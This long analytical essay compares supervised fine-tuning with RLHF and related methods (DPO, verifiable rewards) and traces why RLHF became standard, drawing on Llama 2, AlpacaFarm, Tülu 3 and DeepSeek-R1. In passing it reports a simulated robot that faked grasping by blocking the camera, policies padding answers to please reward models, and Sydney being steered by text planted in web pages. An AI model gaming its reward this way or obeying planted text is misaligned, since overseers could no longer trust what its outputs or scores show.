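Meta released Llama 2-Chat in July 2023, two months after LIMA. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes the model's supervised fine-tuning and RLHF in detail. The team first fine-tuned on public instruction data, but got notably better results when they set aside millions of those examples and used several thousand written by contractors, a result they compare with LIMA's finding. They stopped collecting demonstrations at 27,540. In a check of 180 examples, the supervised model's answers were often as good as the contractors', so the team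 concluded that they could put more of their annotation budget into preference comparisons for RLHF.

Meta eventually collected 1,418,091 comparisons, more than 50 for every demonstration. Contractors wrote a prompt, chose between answers from two versions of the model, and said how much better their choice was. Meta gathered new comparisons every week and used the latest models to write the answers, because a reward model becomes less accurate when the answers no longer resemble those it was trained on.

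The researchers trained five successive RLHF versions of Llama 2. Until the fourth, they fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter model on its own best-scoring answers and trained the smaller models on answers selected from the large model. They added PPO only after that. Much of Llama 2's RLHF was therefore supervised training on answers that a reward model had chosen.

By the third version, Llama 2-Chat beat ChatGPT in more than half of comparisons on both helpfulness and safety, according to Meta's own reward models. This measure was biased toward Llama 2-Chat, because Meta had trained it to score well on those reward models. When GPT-4 was the judge, the advantage was smaller, but the final version still won more than 60% of the time. In a separate test with about 4,000 prompts, none involving programming or reasoning, human raters preferred the largest Llama 2-Chat 36% of the time and ChatGPT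 32.5% of the time, with 31.5% ties.

Touvron and colleagues say that many of them began the project preferring demonstrations, which give a model more information per example, but came to favor reinforcement learning, particularly because it saved time and money. They found that contractors varied a lot as writers, and that a supervised model learns to imitate the bad answers along with the good ones. They expected contractors to agree more when comparing answers, and to be able to judge answers that were better than any they could write. As evidence, they show that the worst answers became rarer from version to version, but they measured this with a reward model.

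Touvron and colleagues did not train a supervised model on the extra demonstrations that the money spent on comparisons could have bought. The check of 180 examples suggests that more demonstrations from the same contractors would have added little, though better writers might have added more. Llama 2 is good evidence that a small, clean set of demonstrations followed by many comparisons makes a strong assistant, and the team found both parts useful.

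### The same comparisons used in different ways

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, came closer to equal conditions. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on 10,000 of Alpaca's demonstrations, had the resulting model write pairs of answers to another 10,000 instructions, and paid crowd workers $3,000 to choose the better answer in each pair. They then used several methods to train copies of the supervised model on these choices. Crowd workers compared each finished model with text-davinci-003 on 805 instructions.

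| Training of LLaMA 7B | Human win rate against text-davinci-003 |
| --- | --- |
| None | 6.5% |
| 10,000 demonstrations | 44.3% |
| 52,000 demonstrations | 40.7% |
| 10,000 demonstrations, then supervised training on the preferred answers | 37.9% |
| 10,000 demonstrations, then supervised training on the reward model's favourite samples | 45.7% |
| 10,000 demonstrations, then PPO | 55.1% |

The demonstrations account for 37.8 points of the improvement and PPO for another 10.8. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the PPO model would beat the supervised model it started from about 61% of the time, well below InstructGPT's 73.4%.

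The table also helps address the problem of extra labels. The last three models all learned from the same human choices, but only PPO clearly improved on the supervised model. Training on 42,000 more demonstrations brought no improvement. In tests with simulated raters, DPO and PPO both had win rates of 46.8%, compared with 36.7% for the supervised model. So comparisons can help a model that has stopped benefiting from more demonstrations, but the result depends on the training method.

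However, text-davinci-003 wrote all of the demonstrations. A model trained to imitate it would be expected to match it at best, no matter how many of its answers the model saw, while training on the crowd workers' choices could make a model better than text-davinci-003. More demonstrations from skilled people might have helped, even though more of Alpaca's did not. Like Alpaca, the supervised model had also inherited some of the effects of RLHF from text-davinci-003.

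PPO's results also depended on the quality of the judgements. Dubois and colleagues used language models to simulate crowd workers cheaply, and deliberately made the simulated choices inconsistent. Human raters preferred the model trained with PPO on these choices to text-davinci-003 only 43% of the time, no more often than they had preferred the supervised model. Training with PPO on GPT-4's more consistent choices raised this to 50%.

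### How much of the gain is length

When asked for the five most common causes of stress, AlpacaFarm's supervised model named five causes in a single sentence. After PPO, the model wrote a numbered list and explained each cause. Its average answer grew from 278 characters to 637. AlpacaFarm found that both crowd workers and simulated raters preferred longer answers.

This preference can produce absurd rankings. In the human study, the small PPO model did slightly better than ChatGPT, which won 52.9% of its comparisons with text-davinci-003. But the researchers had told ChatGPT to keep its answers under 1,000 characters. Without that limit, and with a slightly different automatic judge, ChatGPT won 89% of its comparisons and the PPO model won 44%.

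Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, tried to separate length from everything else. They applied PPO to supervised versions of LLaMA 7B with three sets of comparisons: human choices between answers to questions (WebGPT), pairs ranked by votes on Stack Exchange, and automatically generated pairs of chat replies (RLCD). They sorted answers into groups of similar length and measured how much PPO raised the reward within each group. They also replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores content:

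R = 1 − |length / L − 1|

When the target length L is 156 tokens, a 100-token answer scores 0.64, a 156-token answer scores 1, and a 230-token answer scores 0.53, whether or not the answers are true. The table shows win rates against the supervised model, as judged by AlpacaFarm's simulated raters.

| Comparisons | Average tokens before and after PPO | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate of PPO | Win rate with the length formula |
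| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebGPT | 100, 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack Exchange | 203, 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59, 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The length formula did about as well as reward models trained on tens of thousands of comparisons, which reflects badly on those reward models. It is less clear that the judges were choosing answers by length alone. On WebGPT, the model trained with the formula averaged 118 tokens and did better than picking the longest of eight supervised answers, which averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of the time. The formula was used with a KL penalty, and when the researchers removed the penalty, the answers became longer but the win rate fell to 53%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty prevents repetitive padding, so the model has to reach the target length by writing more descriptive answers.

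Much of the extra length was also unnecessary. Rescaling the rewards during training on WebGPT cut PPO's average answer from 230 tokens to 128, and the judges liked the two versions almost equally. No such fix worked on all three datasets. Because the experiments used small models and no human judges, they don't show how much of InstructGPT's or Llama 2's advantage came from length. Still, they show that a win rate near 60% is weak evidence that a model has learned anything subtle about human preferences.

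### New kinds of prompt and less varied answers

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) asked whether RLHF's advantage holds on prompts unlike those in training. They trained LLaMA 7B on the Reddit summaries and comparisons from OpenAI's 2020 work, then tested it on news articles. For instruction following, they tested AlpacaFarm's models on instructions from other sources, including requests with several steps that build on each other. GPT-4 judged the answers.

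Kirk and colleagues found that the RLHF models did better than the supervised ones on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts, and that their advantage tended to grow as the prompts became less familiar. They add that the results are more nuanced on some of their measures. For instance, the size of a model's drop in performance from familiar to unfamiliar prompts doesn't show which model does better on unfamiliar ones.

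RLHF also reduced variety, substantially among answers to the same prompt and to a somewhat lesser extent across answers to different prompts. The researchers measured this by sampling 16 answers to each of 500 prompts and checking how much they differed in wording and meaning, and whether they contradicted each other. One would expect this reduction from a method that moves probability towards high-scoring answers. It matters mainly to people who want many different answers, such as 16 ideas for a story about the moon landing, rather than one good explanation of it.

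The loss of variety may depend on the prompt. Touvron and colleagues sampled 25 answers to each of ten factual and ten creative prompts. After RLHF, Llama 2-Chat gave nearly the same answer to a factual prompt every time but kept more variety on creative ones. Supervised tuning can also narrow a model's output. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* distinguishes variety in a model's next-token predictions from variety in its finished answers, and reports that the supervised and reward-based stages affect these differently.

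Most of these experiments used models with 7 billion parameters. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) noted that nobody had yet comprehensively compared how supervised and RLHF models change with size.

### What each stage adds in open recipes

Some developers now release a copy of the model after every stage of post-training, so researchers can compare the same model before and after each stage at larger sizes. For *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) trained three sizes of Llama 3.1 with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

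In the table, AlpacaEval 2 measures a length-corrected win rate in chat, IFEval checks whether answers follow precise instructions, MATH contains competition problems, GSM8K contains grade-school math problems, and the safety score is an average over six tests. Higher scores are better on every measure.

| Test | Parameters | After supervised tuning | After DPO | After verifiable rewards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
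| AlpacaEval 2 | 8 billion | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 |
| | 70 billion | 26.3 | 49.6 | 49.8 |
| | 405 billion | 30.4 | 49.8 | 51.4 |
| IFEval | 8 billion | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 |
| | 70 billion | 82.1 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| | 405 billion | 82.4 | 85.0 | 86.0 |
| MATH | 8 billion | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 |
| | 70 billion | 53.7 | 62.3 | 63.0 |
| | 405 billion | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 |
| GSM8K | 8 billion | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 |
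| | 70 billion | 91.1 | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| | 405 billion | 93.6 | 94.2 | 95.5 |
| Safety | 8 billion | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |
| | 70 billion | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 |
| | 405 billion | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 |

DPO had its largest effect on chat, adding about 20 points on AlpacaEval 2 at every model size. That benchmark corrects for length, so longer answers probably don't explain most of the gain. DPO also raised the two smaller models' MATH scores by about 10 points but lowered the largest model's score. The final stage mostly helped with mathematics and following precise instructions, and it hardly changed chat.

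At all three sizes, the model scored highest on safety after supervised tuning alone. The demonstrations included about 111,000 prompts on safety and on requests a model should decline, compared with 13 in LIMA, so demonstrations can teach a model to refuse if there are enough of them. DPO may have lowered the scores by favouring helpful answers over cautious ones, though the table can't show the reason.

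Two tests of knowledge are relevant to the superficial alignment hypothesis. DPO raised TruthfulQA scores by 9 points in the smallest model and 12 in the middle one. On PopQA, which tests recall of facts, the smallest model stayed at 29.3 and the middle one fell from 48.6 to 46.3. Training on comparisons seems to have made the models less likely to repeat misconceptions without helping them recall more facts.

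These gains do not cleanly measure the effect of human feedback, because Lambert and colleagues generated the comparisons synthetically. Many pairs contained one answer from the supervised model and one from another language model. When the other model's answer was better, DPO also trained the supervised model to imitate it, a kind of distillation that might explain some of the improvement in mathematics. The researchers also kept about 65,000 prompts with precise constraints for the later stages. A supervised model trained on good answers to those prompts might have scored higher on IFEval.

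Lambert and colleagues didn't compare DPO with PPO for the recipe either. They chose DPO because it was simple and took fewer resources to experiment with than PPO.

*Olmo 3*, from late 2025, describes a newer model family whose instruction-following models are trained in the same order. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), these models first get supervised training on worked reasoning, then ordinary instruction tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The training on worked reasoning improved mathematics and programming without making answers longer. The developers wanted these models to give shorter, more direct answers, so later stages don't have to make a model wordy.

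*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* also shows why it is hard to compare training methods at equal amounts of computing. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, generating answers takes more time and energy than updating the model. But Olmo 3's developers also used about 4.9 million processor hours to generate synthetic data, some of it for the supervised stages. A comparison that counts only the training runs would therefore understate the computing used for supervised tuning.

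### When a checker replaces human preference

Reinforcement learning has become far more prominent since 2024, largely because of verifiable rewards. This method differs from RLHF in that it replaces the reward model with a checker, which compares an answer with a known solution or runs a program against its tests. A checker works well for arithmetic but cannot be used to judge which explanation of the moon landing suits a six-year-old.

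The best-known example is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning directly on a base model, without demonstrations or human preferences. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes the rewards as fixed rules that checked whether the answer was correct and in the right format. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its answers were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese.

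To fix this, the company started over with supervised training on several thousand demonstrations of readable reasoning, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It then applied reinforcement learning, followed by more supervised training on about 800,000 examples, including the best of the model's own answers. It finished with another round of reinforcement learning, the only one to use a reward model for helpfulness and harmlessness.

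R1 shows that reinforcement learning can greatly improve reasoning when a program can check the answers. This is not evidence for or against RLHF, because the improvement came before DeepSeek used human preferences, and DeepSeek still used them at the end for qualities that its rules could not check.

DeepSeek got better results from fine-tuning smaller models on R1's answers than from applying reinforcement learning to them directly. One of these fine-tuned models is the 32-billion-parameter model that outscored s1 on AIME. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also notes that supervised training with distillation can improve the reasoning of relatively small models more than reinforcement learning does.

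Once a strong teacher exists, supervised training is often the better choice for a smaller model, because the teacher can demonstrate long solutions that the small model would rarely find by trial and error. But DeepSeek needed reinforcement learning to train its teacher.

### Does supervised training only memorise?

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) makes a stronger claim against supervised training. In one of its tasks, a card game called GeneralPoints, the model must combine the numbers on four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all count as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the prompt states the new rule. In the other task, V-IRL, the model must follow directions through city streets. For the test, the researchers changed the rules for giving directions or the surroundings the model saw.

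The experiment compared reinforcement learning with further supervised training, starting both from a model that had already had some supervised training. Reinforcement learning, with a reward for the right outcome, improved performance under the new rules. Further supervised training did not carry over to the new rules, and the model tended to apply the ones it had practised. The initial supervised stage was still necessary, because without it the model's output was too disorderly for reinforcement learning to work.

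*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) attributes much of this failure to the training data. If every prompt states the same rule, a model can learn to ignore the rule and still reproduce every demonstration. When the researchers varied the instructions in the training prompts, supervised models followed instructions they had not seen before. Adding worked reasoning to the demonstrations helped them solve harder problems than those in training. With both changes, supervised training matched or exceeded reinforcement learning on the decision-making tasks they tested. The benefit of varied prompts is not surprising, since T0's developers had also found it.

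Another reply changes the loss. The usual supervised update moves the model in the direction ∇ log π(y\* | x), where y\* is the demonstrated answer. It equals a reinforcement learning update, averaged over the model's own answers, with the reward

r(y) = 1 / π(y\* | x) if y = y\*, and 0 otherwise

A demonstration to which the model gives a probability of 0.5 thus gets a reward of 2, while one with a probability of 0.01 gets 100. Supervised training pushes the model hardest towards the answers it considers least likely, which can encourage it to memorise them. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) identifies this inverse weighting as an important difference between the two methods and corrects for it using only demonstrations. The correction probably also weakens training on some answers that are improbable because they contain something the model needs to learn.

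Reinforcement learning may also make a model forget less of what it already knows. Pari, Shenfeld and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue this for online reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own new answers. Their claim is plausible because those answers are already fairly likely under the model, so learning from them doesn't require it to change much. But a model can still forget when trained on its own answers. Llama 2-Chat's third RLHF version, fine-tuned on the best answers from the version before, got worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta corrected this by including the best answers from all earlier versions.

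All of these studies use tasks with checkable outcomes, so they provide little evidence about comparisons of ordinary prose. Even for checkable tasks, the dispute has narrowed to which demonstrations a developer can supply. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that supervised training generalises to new mixtures of problems if the demonstrations include every required solution method often enough. Reinforcement learning learns a more balanced set of methods by exploring. Developers can probably list the methods a card-playing program will need, but they cannot do this for a general assistant.

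## How RLHF became the standard method

The fairest tests of RLHF came too late to explain why developers first adopted it. AlpacaFarm appeared in May 2023 and Tülu 3 in November 2024, but OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had all built assistants with RLHF by September 2022. These tests may explain why developers kept using the method, but there are at least four other plausible explanations for why they first chose it.

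| Explanation | What one would expect to find |
| --- | --- |
| Proven superiority | Developers adopt RLHF after fair comparisons, and later studies confirm its advantage |
| Visibility | Interest surges after ChatGPT whatever the evidence, and others copy OpenAI's recipe |
| Safety research | Safety researchers adopt RLHF early, for reasons that do not depend on beating supervised tuning |
| Access to data | Companies with users or large budgets adopt RLHF, and others follow when the data gets cheaper |

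These explanations are compatible, and different ones may hold for different developers and years.

### Backflips and safety research

Researchers had trained software agents on people's ratings before 2017, but only on fairly simple tasks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled the idea up to neural networks that controlled simulated robots and played Atari games. Now and then a contractor watched two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. These choices trained the reward model.

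OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took less than an hour of one person's time. The researchers also spent two hours writing a formula to reward backflips, and the robot they trained with it moved less elegantly.

The post presents the method as a step towards safe AI, because a goal written slightly wrong can lead to dangerous behaviour. It credits the research to OpenAI's safety team, in collaboration with DeepMind's. It also reports an early case of over-optimisation, in which a robot that was supposed to grasp an object put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

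Christiano and colleagues did not rely on demonstrations because they wanted to train behaviour that people can recognise but not demonstrate, such as the movements of a robot with many joints and a body unlike a person's. This reason does not apply as easily to language, because most adults can, for example, write an explanation of the moon landing for a child. Demonstrations had therefore become a real alternative when OpenAI moved the method to text.

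In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) explains why he worked on RLHF. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI was to have people judge its actions and train it to act in ways they rated highly. He expected simple versions to run into trouble because the consequences of actions are hard to judge, so he wanted to study methods in which AI systems help people judge them. Those methods need much of the same machinery as RLHF. Most machine learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so he set out to show that it could work.

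The InstructGPT paper gives a similar reason five years later. Ouyang and colleagues, most of whom worked on OpenAI's alignment team, call RLHF "an important building block in several proposals to align superhuman systems". Someone who accepted this could prefer RLHF even if supervised tuning worked just as well on GPT-3. People can't demonstrate a task beyond human ability, but with the right help they might still be able to judge the results.

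This is good evidence for the safety explanation, because the method's developers wrote down their reasons at the time. However, the InstructGPT paper also makes a commercial case. Ouyang and colleagues argue that spending more on alignment was then more cost-effective than training larger models, at least for the requests OpenAI's customers sent. They do not say which reason mattered more to the company.

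### Adoption before ChatGPT

The table shows the main projects that applied RLHF up to the release of ChatGPT.

| Date | Developer | What RLHF trained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 2017 | OpenAI and DeepMind | Simulated robots and Atari players |
| September 2019 | OpenAI | GPT-2, to continue text in a given style and to summarise |
| September 2020 | OpenAI | Summaries of Reddit posts |
| September 2021 | OpenAI | Summaries of whole books |
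| December 2021 | OpenAI | WebGPT, which searches the web to answer questions |
| January 2022 | OpenAI | InstructGPT |
| March 2022 | DeepMind | GopherCite, which supports its answers with quotations |
| April 2022 | Anthropic | An assistant meant to be helpful and harmless |
| September 2022 | DeepMind | Sparrow, a dialogue assistant |
| November 2022 | OpenAI | text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT |

Anthropic and DeepMind built their assistants before ChatGPT existed, so its fame cannot explain why they chose RLHF. Proof that RLHF worked better does not explain it well either. For most of this period, the strongest published evidence was OpenAI's 2020 work on summaries, which was encouraging but did not give the supervised models equivalent data. Anthropic published its assistant only a few weeks after the full InstructGPT paper appeared, so it must have started collecting comparisons before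 then.

Many of the same people were involved at all three companies, so their conclusions were not fully independent. DeepMind (2017) names six people behind the robot and Atari experiments. Two of them, Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, were then at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic. Leike, then at DeepMind, moved to OpenAI and became one of the two team leads on InstructGPT. Geoffrey Irving, who started the team behind OpenAI's 2019 language-model project, left for DeepMind and worked on Sparrow. Amanda Askell worked on InstructGPT at OpenAI and had joined Anthropic by the time the paper came out.

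RLHF therefore spread partly because researchers who believed in it changed jobs and used it again. This fits the safety explanation, since most of them worked on safety. But they had also seen the method work and knew how to implement it. It is unclear from the record which of these reasons led them to use it again.

### ChatGPT's launch

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview. OpenAI (2022) said it had trained the model with RLHF, "using the same methods as InstructGPT" apart from slight differences in data collection. For the supervised stage, trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI mixed these conversations with InstructGPT's data. Trainers then ranked alternative versions of the chatbot's replies, and OpenAI used the rankings to train reward models for PPO. It repeated this process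 several times.

In its announcement, OpenAI credited RLHF with substantial reductions in harmful and untruthful outputs, but it did not compare ChatGPT with a version trained on demonstrations alone. It also acknowledged that the model was wordy partly because trainers preferred longer answers. Some press coverage was less careful, such as The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*, which said that RLHF "has been proven" to produce text that people rate more highly. Raters had preferred InstructGPT to its supervised baseline, but the two models' training data differed too much to prove that RLHF itself was the reason.

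By January 2023, ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users, according to a UBS study quoted in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Commenters there disagreed about how much RLHF had contributed. One called it "approximately the only difference" between ChatGPT and GPT-3. Christiano replied that other factors mattered much more: OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly to users, anyone could easily try it, and most people had not noticed how good language models had become. He thought supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

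Leike made some of the same points in a 2023 interview. He said ChatGPT was not fundamentally more capable than earlier models, and the same basic models had been available on the API for almost a year. But he said OpenAI had made the model more aligned with what people wanted to do with it, and counted both this and the chat interface as progress.

OpenAI released text-davinci-003 the same week as ChatGPT. That model had also been trained with PPO, but it was offered on the paid API and attracted far less public attention. RLHF alone was therefore not enough to cause a sensation, and ChatGPT's free chat page must have mattered a great deal. This rough comparison does not show whether a supervised chatbot on the same page would have done as well.

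Participants in the discussion looked for a chatbot that could provide evidence on this question. One mentioned Character.AI, whose role-playing chatbots impressed people and seemed to rely on prompts and fine-tuning on dialogue, but added that the company might have used RLHF too. Another pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which behaved so badly in early 2023 that the commenter called it "economically unviable". If Microsoft had trained Sydney only on chat transcripts, its failure would suggest that RLHF was commercially necessary.

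However, the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* show that the claim about Sydney's training was another writer's guess. Users were also trying to steer Sydney by planting text in the web pages it searched, an attack that ChatGPT did not face at the time. One commenter pointed out that, regardless of how Microsoft trained Sydney, average scores on ordinary tasks reveal little about how a chatbot will behave when thousands of people try to make it misbehave, and a large company may care more about that behavior than about average scores.

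Christiano was answering the charge that RLHF research had sped up dangerous AI development, so a small commercial effect suited his case and a large one suited his main critic's. Still, he was one of the method's inventors, and two months after ChatGPT's launch he wrote that "imitation learning works nearly as well". He probably would not have said so if RLHF's superiority had been common knowledge among the people who built it.

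### Open developers and the delay before DPO

ChatGPT drew attention to RLHF. Lambert, who built an RLHF team at the AI company Hugging Face shortly after the launch, writes that the method accounted for much of the interest in post-training in early 2023. If RLHF became standard because ChatGPT made it visible, we would expect outside developers to have copied the recipe that OpenAI had just described.

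Most open developers instead imitated ChatGPT through supervised training. Alpaca, Vicuna, Koala and Dolly, all released in the spring of 2023, were trained this way, often on answers from OpenAI's models. Open-source RLHF software had begun to appear before ChatGPT, so a complete lack of tools does not explain this choice. Lambert recalls many papers that tried to approximate RLHF's results with a limited amount of instruction tuning.

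For this reason, a count of papers on RLHF would reveal little about why developers used it. The count would include papers that criticised the method or proposed replacing it with 1,000 demonstrations. It would measure attention to RLHF, and all four explanations are consistent with attention growing after a famous product appeared.

Developers of open models adopted preference training about a year after ChatGPT's release, mostly through DPO. Rafailov and colleagues published DPO in May 2023, but Lambert writes that no clearly influential model used it until that autumn, when Hugging Face released Zephyr-Beta and the Allen Institute for AI released Tülu 2. Lambert worked on both, and says these early successes depended on finding a lower learning rate, the setting that controls how much each update changes a model. By his account, developers needed some preference training to release a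 good model from late 2023 onward.

RLHF was already famous in early 2023, so visibility does not explain the delay well. The cost fell in the meantime. DPO was simpler to run than PPO, and the developers of Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 did not have to pay people for new comparisons because they used UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers rated by GPT-4. Access to data explains this part of the history better than it explains the large companies' choices.

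Developers dropped PPO as soon as a simpler method worked, but they kept the comparisons. If they had only wanted to imitate OpenAI, they would probably have kept PPO too. Their choice suggests that comparisons improved their models in their own tests, as the experiments on Tülu 3 later confirmed.

Of the documented decisions to use RLHF, Meta's comes closest to supporting the explanation that the method became standard because it worked better. Many of Llama 2's researchers came to favour reinforcement learning over demonstrations after seeing results, but those results did not come from a fair comparison. Meta also knew what OpenAI had done when it began the project, so ChatGPT's visibility may have partly influenced its decision to try RLHF on that scale.

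### Users, contractors and money

OpenAI had an advantage in collecting prompts. Ouyang and colleagues report that contractors had to write the prompts for the first InstructGPT models, because GPT-3's customers did not often send instructions. Customers began to send them once early supervised versions were available, but they were not representative of the public. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waitlist that had started with its own employees.

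ChatGPT gave OpenAI a much larger source of feedback. Users could flag bad answers and could win up to $500 in API credits for reporting problems. In its announcement, OpenAI gave feedback as a reason for the release but did not say whether it would use the reports as training data for RLHF.

A company could use RLHF without having customers. Anthropic had no public chatbot in April 2022 and paid crowd workers to talk to its models and choose between their answers. DeepMind also recruited paid participants for Sparrow, and Meta's contractors wrote the prompts for most of its human comparisons. All of these companies could afford human judgements at a price that kept many open groups out. So if access to data explains who used RLHF, a company's budget mattered more than whether it had users.

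Money was not enough either, since Google could certainly have paid for comparisons but had no comparable assistant open to the public when ChatGPT came out. Its researchers had shown with FLAN in 2021 that instruction tuning works on unseen tasks. Google had trained FLAN mainly to produce short, checkable answers and had not launched it as a chatbot, so the lack of a public assistant is not good evidence that the supervised approach had lost, though it is sometimes taken that way. No company gave a supervised assistant a launch like ChatGPT's, so the two methods never competed directly in the market.

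### What developers do now

Preference training is still part of the standard recipe but no longer dominates it. The table summarises four recipes that Lambert treats as representative of their periods.

| Model | Main stages after pretraining |
| --- | --- |
| InstructGPT (2022) | Supervised tuning, then PPO with a reward model |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | Supervised tuning, then DPO, then verifiable rewards |
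| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | Supervised tuning on reasoning, verifiable rewards, more supervised tuning, then verifiable rewards together with preference reward models |
| Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash | Supervised tuning, then separate specialist models trained with reinforcement learning, then distillation into one model |

The last step in Xiaomi's recipe is multi-teacher on-policy distillation. Developers first train a specialist model for each of several areas, such as mathematics or programming. A single student model then writes its own answers, and the specialists guide its choice of tokens. The student learns from teachers, as in supervised distillation, but trains on its own output, as in reinforcement learning. According to Lambert, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and DeepSeek V4 each use more than ten specialists, and Kimi K3 uses nine. He adds that developers are far from unanimous about the technique.

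Reinforcement learning also takes up a growing share of computing. DeepSeek used about 147,000 processor hours for R1's reinforcement learning, compared with 2.8 million to pretrain its base model. By 2026, a single experiment on scaling reinforcement learning could take up to 100,000 processor hours, about two-thirds of what R1's reinforcement learning used.

Lambert writes that ChatGPT and Claude now go through many rounds of post-training, but that developers of the most complex models do not publish their full methods. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies that made RLHF famous, still rely on human comparisons, or how much those comparisons improve their models.

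Published training recipes are some evidence that RLHF did not survive mainly because ChatGPT made it visible. Attention moved to reasoning models and verifiable rewards after 2024, but developers such as DeepSeek and the Allen Institute for AI still trained on preferences. If they had done so only because it was fashionable, more of them would probably have dropped the stage by then. Habit could explain some of this, but these teams have changed nearly every other part of the recipe.

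Early adopters of RLHF may also have benefited from the software and experience they gained, apart from any benefit of training on human preferences. Lambert notes that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards builds extensively on the infrastructure and ideas of RLHF. A company that had learned to run PPO on a large language model in 2022 already had much of what it needed when reinforcement learning began to improve reasoning. This could help explain why early adopters did well, even if supervised tuning would have made an equally good chatbot at the time.
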